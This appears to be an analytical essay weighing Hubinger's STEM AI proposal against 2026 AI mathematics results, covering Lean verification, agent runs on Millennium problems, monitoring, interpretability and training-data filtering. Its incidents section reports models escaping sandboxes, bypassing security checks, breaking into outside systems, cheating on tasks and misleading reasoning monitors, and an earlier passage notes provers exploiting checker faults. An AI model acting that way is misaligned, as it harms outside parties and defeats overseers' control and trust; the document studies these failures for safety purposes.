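Provers have sometimes exploited faults in their checking environment to pass without a real proof. Comparator therefore builds the solution in a sandbox and checks the exported proof outside it. In its strictest mode it uses several independently written kernels, so a bug in one is unlikely to let an invalid proof pass. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and lists "unaligned AI" among the situations that call for this level of checking. The method allows for a prover that is neither ignorant nor honest, but it assumes that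 Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, the kernels don't all share a bug, and the challenge file contains no human error.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, argues that formalization reduces the human job to checking that the formal statement is the theorem people meant. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how small that job can be. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude, which Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* puts at 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Nobody can read that much code, but the statement takes only a few lines. In Mathlib it is essentially this:

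```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean statement is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part one half, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point where the function is undefined but Lean must still assign it a value. Experts had reviewed this definition before the proof existed, and the people checking Alpöge's proof began by confirming that it proved exactly this statement. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean expressed "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

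It can be harder to agree on what the statement should be. OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem, and a committee of physicists later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit points out that the official problem description excludes "weak existence", which shows that some limiting theory exists without establishing the properties it should have. He argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence. Even if he is right, the Lean proof could be flawless, because he objects to what OpenAI said it had proved.

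### What supports the manuscripts without Lean code?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and will add more as it obtains them.

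Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, by the repository's own figure, about 42 percent of the principal results have Lean code. If the same share holds for all 722 manuscripts, roughly 300 have Lean code and 420 do not.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. A referee can easily miss a sign error, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step if it had been part of a Lean proof.

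Three withdrawals among about 420 manuscripts is a rate of less than 1 percent, but this is a lower bound on the error rate because it counts only errors found within a day. Infobae reports that OpenAI later corrected other manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the manuscripts without Lean verification.

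Readers of these manuscripts have to rely on the model's checking of its own work, OpenAI's internal audit, and whatever review experts have managed. thezvi makes a reasonable case for optimism. Summaries of the model's reasoning show that it spends much of its effort on verification. Many mathematicians would also love to catch a mistake, so a badly flawed collection should have produced more reported errors.

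However, people can only find errors in papers they read. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts near his field of number theory and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings.

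Without Lean, the model would have to check its own work very accurately. The number of published families is about a tenth of the number of problems attempted, so suppose that one attempt in ten is correct and that the model's check passes 95 percent of the correct attempts. For 95 percent of the passed attempts to be correct, the check can let through only about one flawed attempt in 180. The model graders in QEDBENCH and similar tests fell far short of that.

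The calculation is too pessimistic if the model flags most of its failures, as GPT-5.5 often did on BrokenArXiv. But thezvi reports that the prompt instructed the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open, which discourages flagging failures.

The manuscripts with Lean code provide some evidence about the others, since the same model wrote them all. They would be better evidence if OpenAI had chosen at random which ones to formalize. An attempt to formalize a flawed proof tends to get stuck at the flaw, so the flawed manuscripts are more likely to be among those without code. It would help to know how many formalizations OpenAI attempted, and how many failed because of a mathematical error rather than because Mathlib lacked the necessary background. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced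 the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

### What "checked in Lean" means for the written paper

Even a manuscript with Lean code may contain a faulty written proof, because the code can prove the same theorem in a different way. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

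Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. In another, both the bound and the proof method differ. They make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

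If the only test is whether Lean accepts the theorem, a prover gets no credit for following the paper's argument. When that argument is faulty, the quickest way to pass may be to find a different one. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who builds on one of the paper's lemmas may be relying on a claim that nobody has checked.

A written explanation can also be correct but too hard to read to be useful. In August 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used language models to prove that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that they verified the proof in Lean, but that Buckmaster found the models' English explanation barely readable. The two then started working through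 the proof step by step and rewriting it for other researchers.

In this case, the check worked without anyone finding the argument convincing. Checking a prose proof requires understanding it, so an unreadable one normally remains in doubt. With Lean, people can establish that a theorem is true first and try to understand the proof later, which may not take long. Superinteressante reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University condensed the argument of one 49-page paper from OpenAI's October release into half a page within weeks.

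### An independent score does not make an ignorant system

Lean's kernel checks only the file it is given, so a pass is good evidence about the theorem but doesn't indicate what kind of system wrote the proof. A small network trained only on formal mathematics would get the same result as a general assistant that has learned from millions of conversations what people believe and overlook, if both submitted the same file.

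Formal checking makes the score independent of human judgement, but it does not remove models of humans from the system being scored. General language models produced Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof, and Lean could still verify it. The language models' unreadable explanation does not show that they know little about people, because a model can know a great deal about readers and still write badly for them.

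STEM AI was meant to keep a system's knowledge of people from corrupting any human check on its work. Lean protects only the part of the work that people have stated formally. People still have to check the accompanying paper, the code comments and any advice about using the result, and they can be misled. In Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a city's transit network, a proof assistant could verify that a timetable never puts two trains on the same section of track at once. It could not check whether the builders had specified the right requirements, and a system that models people might be able to identify which ones they had forgotten.

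Of the four conditions, formal checking helps most with the one about models of people. It helps only by removing a reason to develop such models, and it does not reduce the knowledge of people that a prover inherits from a general base model.

A proof assistant also makes STEM-only training more practical, because developers no longer need human grading to teach a system to write proofs. But they still choose the base model, and most have chosen a general one.

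Lean helps a little with the condition about optimization. It can check each attempt as soon as it ends, so developers can train on one attempt at a time without asking an overseer how promising each step looks. This makes it easier to reward a prover myopically, but a Lean proof doesn't show whether the network that wrote it was searching internally, or for what.

Formal checking leaves the transparency condition untouched. The kernel inspects every step of the proof and none of the computation that produced it.

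## Are the research systems of 2026 confined to mathematics in what they can reach and think about?

Several of the most famous mathematical results of 2026 came from AI agents, which are copies of a general language model that use tools and work through long tasks in many steps. Engineers can restrict what these agents do by isolating the computers they run on, but Hubinger's sandbox limits what a system thinks about.

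### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It asks whether the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid in three dimensions can grow without bound in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it can. In the proof's solution, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion, and a vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its energy stays finite.

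OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. It had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones while it was still training. The agents could run code and read from a cached copy of the internet. They worked in groups whose members exchanged messages, and the group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

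Staff redirected the work as results came in. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle an easier version of the question, for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it mid-run.

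The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. The agents had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens on this problem. Divided among 10,000 agents, that is 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. Willison estimates that the output on all the problems together would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

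### Claude, the zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's August result was a by-product of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros the hypothesis concerns have real part one half. An unreleased research version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 percent by combining several earlier lines of work.

According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and instructs. Two developed the key ideas, 13 gave them suggestions, 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments,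 and two helped write the paper. The subagents wrote hundreds of programs and compared their claims with known zeros. They also downloaded 54 research papers to check whether anyone had already proved the result. The two sessions used 31 million tokens in total, about one four-thousandth of the output on Navier–Stokes.

The proof of the full hypothesis followed in November. The primary account is a four-page note that Levent Alpöge released with the Lean code on November 20. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes it at length. Alpöge writes that he steered the work toward combining two ideas from a much simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His example involves theta lifts, which carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. The proof needed a chain of these lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X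 for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected other mathematicians to find this astonishing. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

The note gives much more information about the collaboration than about the system. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the announcement did not name the version of Claude and that Anthropic had made no public statement. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog, Persiflage (2026) cannot tell how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much better models and more computing power.

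None of this matters for the theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled it and several independently written programs had checked it. The system behind this result is the least documented of the three.

| | Navier–Stokes | Zeta zeros | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal OpenAI model, still in training | Unreleased research version of Claude | Claude, version not named |
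| Agents | About 10,000 at once | About 60 subagents | Not known |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | A day and a half for the successful session | About six weeks |
| Outside material | Cached copy of the internet | Research papers downloaded during the work | Not known |
| Human part | Chose the problems, moved agents and passed on ideas | Mostly encouragement | A mathematician steered the approach |

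People disagree about how independently the AI worked. In Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, the mathematician Nestor Guillen takes the AI's exchanges with Alpöge as a sign that it worked "more like a tool". But Alpöge said he had not mastered all the mathematics in the proof, which is unusual for someone using a tool. Sumner could not have steered the mathematics of the August result at all.

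### Beyond the problem itself

A cached copy of the internet protects outsiders well, because agents can read its pages but cannot post on them. But Hubinger also wanted to limit what the model thinks about, and the cached copy does the opposite by exposing it to whatever people have published on those pages, probably including descriptions of how companies train and test AI.

Outside material can also reach a model through its training, which isolating the computers during a run does not prevent. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related fluid problems for almost a year and put all their drafts into Codex. Willison quotes Buckmaster's complaint that he asked OpenAI whether the new model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It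 cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

Anthropic's description of the zeta work includes thoughts that are not mathematical. Claude doubted that it could make progress, perhaps because it had learned in training that open problems are hard and that AI models have limits. Sumner's messages, mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself", seem to have helped, though they may have worked simply as instructions to continue. Even so, doubt about what an AI can do is self-knowledge, and it affected how long the model tried. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist check its paper, which required some idea of how mathematicians come to accept a result.

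The zeta system is rated "not met" on the transparency condition because its makers' account contradicts the claim the tools were meant to confirm. The other two are rated "not disclosed", although both used general models and there is little reason to expect a different answer for them.

### Can an 88-hour run be myopic?

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose each message is a step, an agent sends 270 messages, and the only reward comes with the finished proof. The first message then receives about γ²⁷⁰ of that reward.

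| Discount factor γ | Share of the final reward that reaches the first message |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully myopic) | 0 |
| 0.9 | Less than a trillionth |
| 0.99 | About 7% |
| 0.999 | About 76% |

Training that is myopic at every step could not teach an agent to open a promising line of attack this way. An overseer would instead have to score each message for how promising it looked, as in Farquhar and colleagues' method. For research mathematics, that overseer would need to be very good.

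Myopia over a whole episode is easier to reconcile with such work. If the 88-hour run counts as one episode, a model that cared only about proving the theorem before the run ended would satisfy Hubinger's condition on the weaker reading. However, the condition then protects against much less. In a two-minute attempt at an olympiad problem, a prover has no time to benefit from extra computing power or a way around a restriction, but over several days it might benefit from both without caring what happens afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the similar point that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

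It is also unclear where the episode ended, because OpenAI replaced the model during the run and a newer version continued from ideas that an older one had written down. If the company later trains on the agents' messages, those messages will help shape the agents' successors. A model that had goals for its successors could use the messages to pursue them, though OpenAI's account contains no sign that this one did. OpenAI does not describe the rewards it used in training, nor does Anthropic for the zeta model, so the verdict on optimization is "not disclosed" for all three systems.

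### Agents that direct other agents

Hubinger left unsolved the problem that a sandboxed model might create other models that think outside the sandbox. A subagent is a mild case of this problem. If it runs on the same parameters as the agent that started it, it brings no new knowledge, and inspecting those parameters would cover every copy.

The instructions differ from copy to copy, however. Even if developers confirmed that a model thinks only about mathematics when a person gives it a theorem, they would not know what it thinks about after reading thousands of messages from other agents, which no person wrote or reviewed in advance. The Navier–Stokes work also passed through several systems, including Codex, GPT-6 Astra and two versions of the internal model, and a guarantee for one would not automatically hold for another.

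In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI later tested the same model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significantly better way to adjust the size of the training steps.

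That is an engineering problem, so it falls within the domain Hubinger allowed. But its product is a network that has learned to predict text written by people. A perfectly sandboxed STEM AI that was good at this benchmark would produce models with the kind of knowledge that its own training had left out.

### Incidents outside the assigned setting

The unit distance model also left its sandbox (an isolated test environment) during the same benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only inside the company, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them. It followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another task, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately and got around a security check that had blocked it, openly stating why it was doing this.

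OpenAI suspended access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention by July 20. thezvi objects that the changes mostly catch attempts and don't remove the motive. OpenAI says that training against the new tests made the model's behaviour safer. But when OpenAI replayed the earlier situations, it reported how many misaligned actions the safeguards caught, not how often the model still tried, so these results don't answer the objection.

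Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The company later found a fourth incident. All four happened during security exercises in which the prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In its later assessment, Anthropic found that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

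Other cases involved different models and different faults. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a security test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which also got full marks on the 2026 olympiad problems. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI disclosed in a 37-page report that some agents had left their test environments and collaborated with one another, while others had cheated on tasks unrelated to security. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's statement that misalignment had begun to cause "new types of real-world impact". Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Center, told Scientific American that people have lumped these incidents together although the failures differed.

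Most of this is weak evidence about how AI systems behave when they do mathematics. In Anthropic's four incidents, the model had been told to attack a computer system, a task nobody gives a theorem prover. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and neither company reports anything similar from the Navier–Stokes or zeta work.

The unit distance model is more relevant, because it had done research mathematics and then left its sandbox while working on an engineering task. Along with its mathematical ability, it had the persistence and technical knowledge it used to get out. A prover trained only on mathematics would lack that technical knowledge, but a STEM AI trained on all of engineering might have a good deal of it, since engineering includes computer security. Excluding knowledge of people would not remove this technical knowledge.

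### What transparency tools can show about a model doing mathematics

The easiest way to find out what a model is thinking about is to read what it writes while it works, but no one could read all 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, it would take one person about 740 years without a break.

Other models can do much of the transcript reading. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. A thought about what a referee will overlook is harder to search for than a web address, because it has no fixed form and may look like ordinary concern for clear exposition in a mathematical text.

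Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to why a model acts as it does. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this as what the model believed. Anthropic then tested the explanation by resampling, restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript with different evidence to see whether its actions changed. With stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone.

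Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that nothing was real misled them too, but they caught the other incidents they were tested on.

Resampling would be easy to adapt to mathematics. Researchers could restart a prover from the middle of a proof, tell it in some runs that an expert will read the result and in others that no expert will, and compare the continuations. If its argument became less careful when it was told that no expert would read it, that would be good evidence that it was thinking about readers. If the argument didn't change, that would be weaker evidence that it wasn't thinking about them, since the model might not believe what the researchers told it.

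Interpretability tools examine the network's internal activity directly and can trace a simple calculation reasonably well. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how a small Claude model adds 36 and 59. Some components estimated the size of the sum while others worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match its computation. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work and captured only part of what the network computed.

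The findings are less definite for longer tasks. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during its incident and concluded that this activity "weakly" suggested a mismatch between what the model stated and its internal state. The examination covered one model in one transcript, and the investigators already knew what they were looking for.

It is much easier to refute Hubinger's condition with these tools than to confirm it. One clear thought about a grader, like the one in the Mythos 5.1 transcript on a mathematics problem, shows that a model has thought about something outside its domain, but no number of clean transcripts or traced calculations can show that it never does.

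OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes run, Anthropic's account of the zeta result, and the papers on AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof report no check that the models thought only about mathematics. OpenAI monitored and isolated its agents, but these safeguards applied to what the agents did. Checking a general model would hardly be worth the effort, since it would almost certainly fail. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter prover would be a much better candidate, because it is far smaller and the answer is not obvious.

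## Could a system trained without knowledge of people have kept up?

In 2020 Hubinger left open whether STEM AI would be competitive to train, that is, whether a team with a reasonable lead could train its system this way without losing that lead. Machine learning had already made progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but it was unclear how well these methods would scale on difficult problems compared with language modelling.

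The question treats mathematics and language as separate domains. That still seemed reasonable in July 2024, when the best prover outside geometry was AlphaProof, whose network had learned mainly from code and mathematics. By late 2026, language modelling had become the usual way to scale up mathematics AI. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) put general models in a simple loop with Lean, much like AlphaProof Nexus's basic agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved 670 of 672 Putnam problems this way. GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six problems from the 2026 olympiad and eight of 236 statements listed as open.

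They also used 100 research problems that mathematicians had already solved, of which AlphaProof had proved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model with downloadable parameters, matched that score at an estimated 30 cents per problem and reached 64 with a limit of $4.89. The general model may have seen prose solutions to these problems in training, which weakens the result as a test of reasoning. However, familiarity with the literature is also an advantage of general models.

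General models therefore won, but these results don't show whether knowing about people helped them, because their training text included both mathematics and information about people.

### Why general models pulled ahead

Most mathematical knowledge is in prose, which a system that can learn only from formal proofs cannot use. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) noted that even the largest collection of formal proofs, which combined the libraries of five proof assistants, held only about 500 megabytes. At four bytes per token, that is about 125 million tokens. A single public dataset of mathematical web text has 133 billion, roughly a thousand times as many.

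A general model's training cost is also shared among many products. Researchers often estimate the number of arithmetic operations in training as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model behind BFS-Prover, an open Lean prover, this gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²³

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) puts the total for its small prover, trained from scratch, at about 3.8 × 10²⁰, or 2,000 times less. BFS-Prover's developers didn't have to pay for the larger computation because Alibaba had already trained the Qwen model for general use and released it. The developer of a STEM AI would have to pay for all of its training and recover the cost from technical customers alone.

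Provers built on general models also improve whenever those models do. In Moalla and colleagues' loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a spending limit of $25 per problem to solve 66 of the 100 research problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved as many with a limit below $9, and the researchers had trained neither model.

### A geometry agent trained on 13,000 examples

Pretrained models also need far fewer examples to learn a new task. The clearest measurement comes from InternGeometry, the geometry agent described in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from InternThinker-32B, a language model that already reasons at length in prose. InternGeometry's two main competitors are specialized systems trained on synthetic theorems.

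| System | Geometry training examples | Olympiad problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | About 300 million | 42 |
| SeedGeometry | About 230 million | 43 |
| InternGeometry | About 13,000 | 44 |

At each turn, InternGeometry reasons in prose and then either adds a point or line to the diagram or proposes an intermediate claim. A symbolic engine checks the step and returns the result. The agent can take up to 200 turns, and a memory program condenses earlier turns to keep the history short.

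The developers first fine-tuned the agent on 7,000 examples, which they made by translating existing geometry problems from natural language. It then solved 22 of the 50 test problems. After reinforcement learning on another 6,000 synthetic problems, which got harder as the agent improved, it solved 44. When it was trained on the same synthetic problems in mixed order, it solved only 38.

The developers also measured how much prose reasoning contributed. An agent that could add constructions but not propose intermediate claims solved 35 problems. When they removed the extended prose reasoning as well, it solved 23.

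The figure of 13,000 examples excludes InternThinker's earlier training, which used vastly more text than the geometry data. InternGeometry also uses an improved symbolic engine, with extra theorems and a way to adjust a whole diagram at once, so some of its success doesn't come from the language model. It had 256 attempts at each problem with 200 turns each, which allows 51,200 calls to the engine. AlphaGeometry 2's best single search tree makes at most about 16,400 suggestions, although the full system runs several trees.

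Even so, the experiment is good evidence that general training can replace a great deal of specialized data. It is much weaker evidence that specialized training falls behind, because AlphaGeometry 2 solved only two fewer problems. The specialized systems had kept up in geometry, where programs can generate as many theorems as needed. Pretraining is a bigger advantage in fields where data is harder to generate. InternGeometry's prose reasoning also shows no sign of drawing on knowledge of people, since it consists of summarizing progress, analysing the problem and planning the next steps.

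### Provers that invent their own problems

A system could avoid human text by inventing theorems and proving them, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Poesia and colleagues built such a system, Minimo, which starts with random parameters and the axioms of one field. As the network writes a conjecture, a program lists the symbols that could legally come next, so even an untrained network produces well-formed statements. The network then searches for proofs and trains on those it finds. When a search fails, the training procedure takes something the system proved along the way and treats it as if it had been the goal. The network also learns which conjectures were hard to prove, and tries to write ones that are difficult but that it can still prove.

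Minimo improved in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. It also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a Lean teaching game, neither of which it had trained on. Its training was about as purely mathematical as training can be, but the mathematics was elementary.

Poesia and colleagues point out that the axioms of mathematics don't determine which statements are worth proving, whereas the rules of chess decide who wins. Longer experiments have run into this problem. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), the Self-play Theorem Prover tended to concentrate on a few topics even when it started from varied statements.

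Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied the problem over much longer training runs. They used one model to propose problems and another to solve them. When the proposer was rewarded only for difficulty, it learned to write contrived statements, and more than 80 percent of them ended in a conclusion of the form "A or B". The researchers therefore added a third model, the Guide, which scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the solver has not yet proved. The proposer's reward became

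R = (1 − s) × g

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed and g is the Guide's score. The first factor is set to zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30 percent in its batch.

After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more of the 3,323 target problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. But it shows that a small network can keep improving for a long time if it continues to get good problems.

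This system still depends on knowledge from people. All three models started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which descends from a general language model. Bailey and colleagues also read the generated problems during a long trial run and adjusted the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they saw, so the Guide applies a human idea of a good problem.

Other researchers are trying to replace that judgement with a calculation. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposed problem if training on it would change the solver's parameters in much the same direction as training on a verified proof of a related theorem. It too starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) propose a mathematical measure of how varied the generated theorems are. They also prove that self-play can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially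 if the theorems are sufficiently well connected to one another. Whether real mathematics has this property is an empirical question.

Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof, a prover with 1 billion parameters, in less than three days on a handful of chips. It learned from 10 billion tokens of mathematical and code-related web text, 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and its own successful proofs. NanoProof solved 50.8 percent of the miniF2F problems, compared with 88.1 percent for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 99.6 percent for Seed-Prover. It beat two earlier provers of the same type while using about 7 and 90 times less computation, but it cannot yet solve olympiad or Putnam problems.

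NanoProof used roughly 63,000 times less computation than AlphaProof, so its score is weak evidence about the limits of the approach. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with search can compete with large general models at equal compute. Hubinger left a similar question open six years earlier.

Specialized systems still do well on narrow tasks where answers can be checked quickly. Geometry is the best example, and AlphaProof made some of AlphaProof Nexus's harder proofs cheaper to find.

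### Few laboratories had a reason to try

No laboratory appears to have trained a large model on mathematics while excluding information about people. This is only weak evidence that such a model would have fallen behind, because laboratories had little commercial reason to build one. The companies with enough computing power sell general assistants, and a mathematics-only model would have been an additional expense with fewer customers. Its main benefit would have been safety, which is hard to charge for.

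Suppose, using invented numbers, that the restricted approach has a 50 percent chance of working, and that laboratories would have ignored it with a probability of 95 percent if it worked and 99 percent if it didn't. Learning that they ignored it would only lower the chance that it works from 50 to about 49 percent.

Google DeepMind's choices are more informative because it tried something similar. AlphaProof's results in 2024 suggest that the approach had promise, but the company then used Gemini to write the proofs in AlphaProof Nexus. It presumably had good reasons, though these could be cost and convenience as much as any limit on what a specialized network can learn.

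The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up founded by one of the main contributors to AlphaZero. Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, and wants a system that learns by trial and error instead. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion.

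Silver is aiming for greater ability, not safety. He wants a system that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge", which could well include knowledge of people if the system's experience includes them. Still, if the company succeeds, it will be much harder to argue that a powerful system has to start from human writing.

### Removing a subject before training

A developer could also take a middle course by filtering unwanted material out of human text before training on it. The hope is that the model will lack that knowledge altogether, whereas later training often only suppresses knowledge a model already has.

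In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To build a filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which took out 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and returned the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

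When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on the target subject. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall. The models remained resistant to relearning the missing biology through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, and fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of that knowledge. By contrast, 100 examples were enough to restore Goedel-Prover-V2's suppressed ability to call tools.

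The filtered models still answered the biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A prover trained without knowledge of people could likewise learn a good deal about them from a web page, so filtering would have to be combined with limits on what the system can read while it works.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving the rest of biology. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was only about 30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for filtering much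 larger models.

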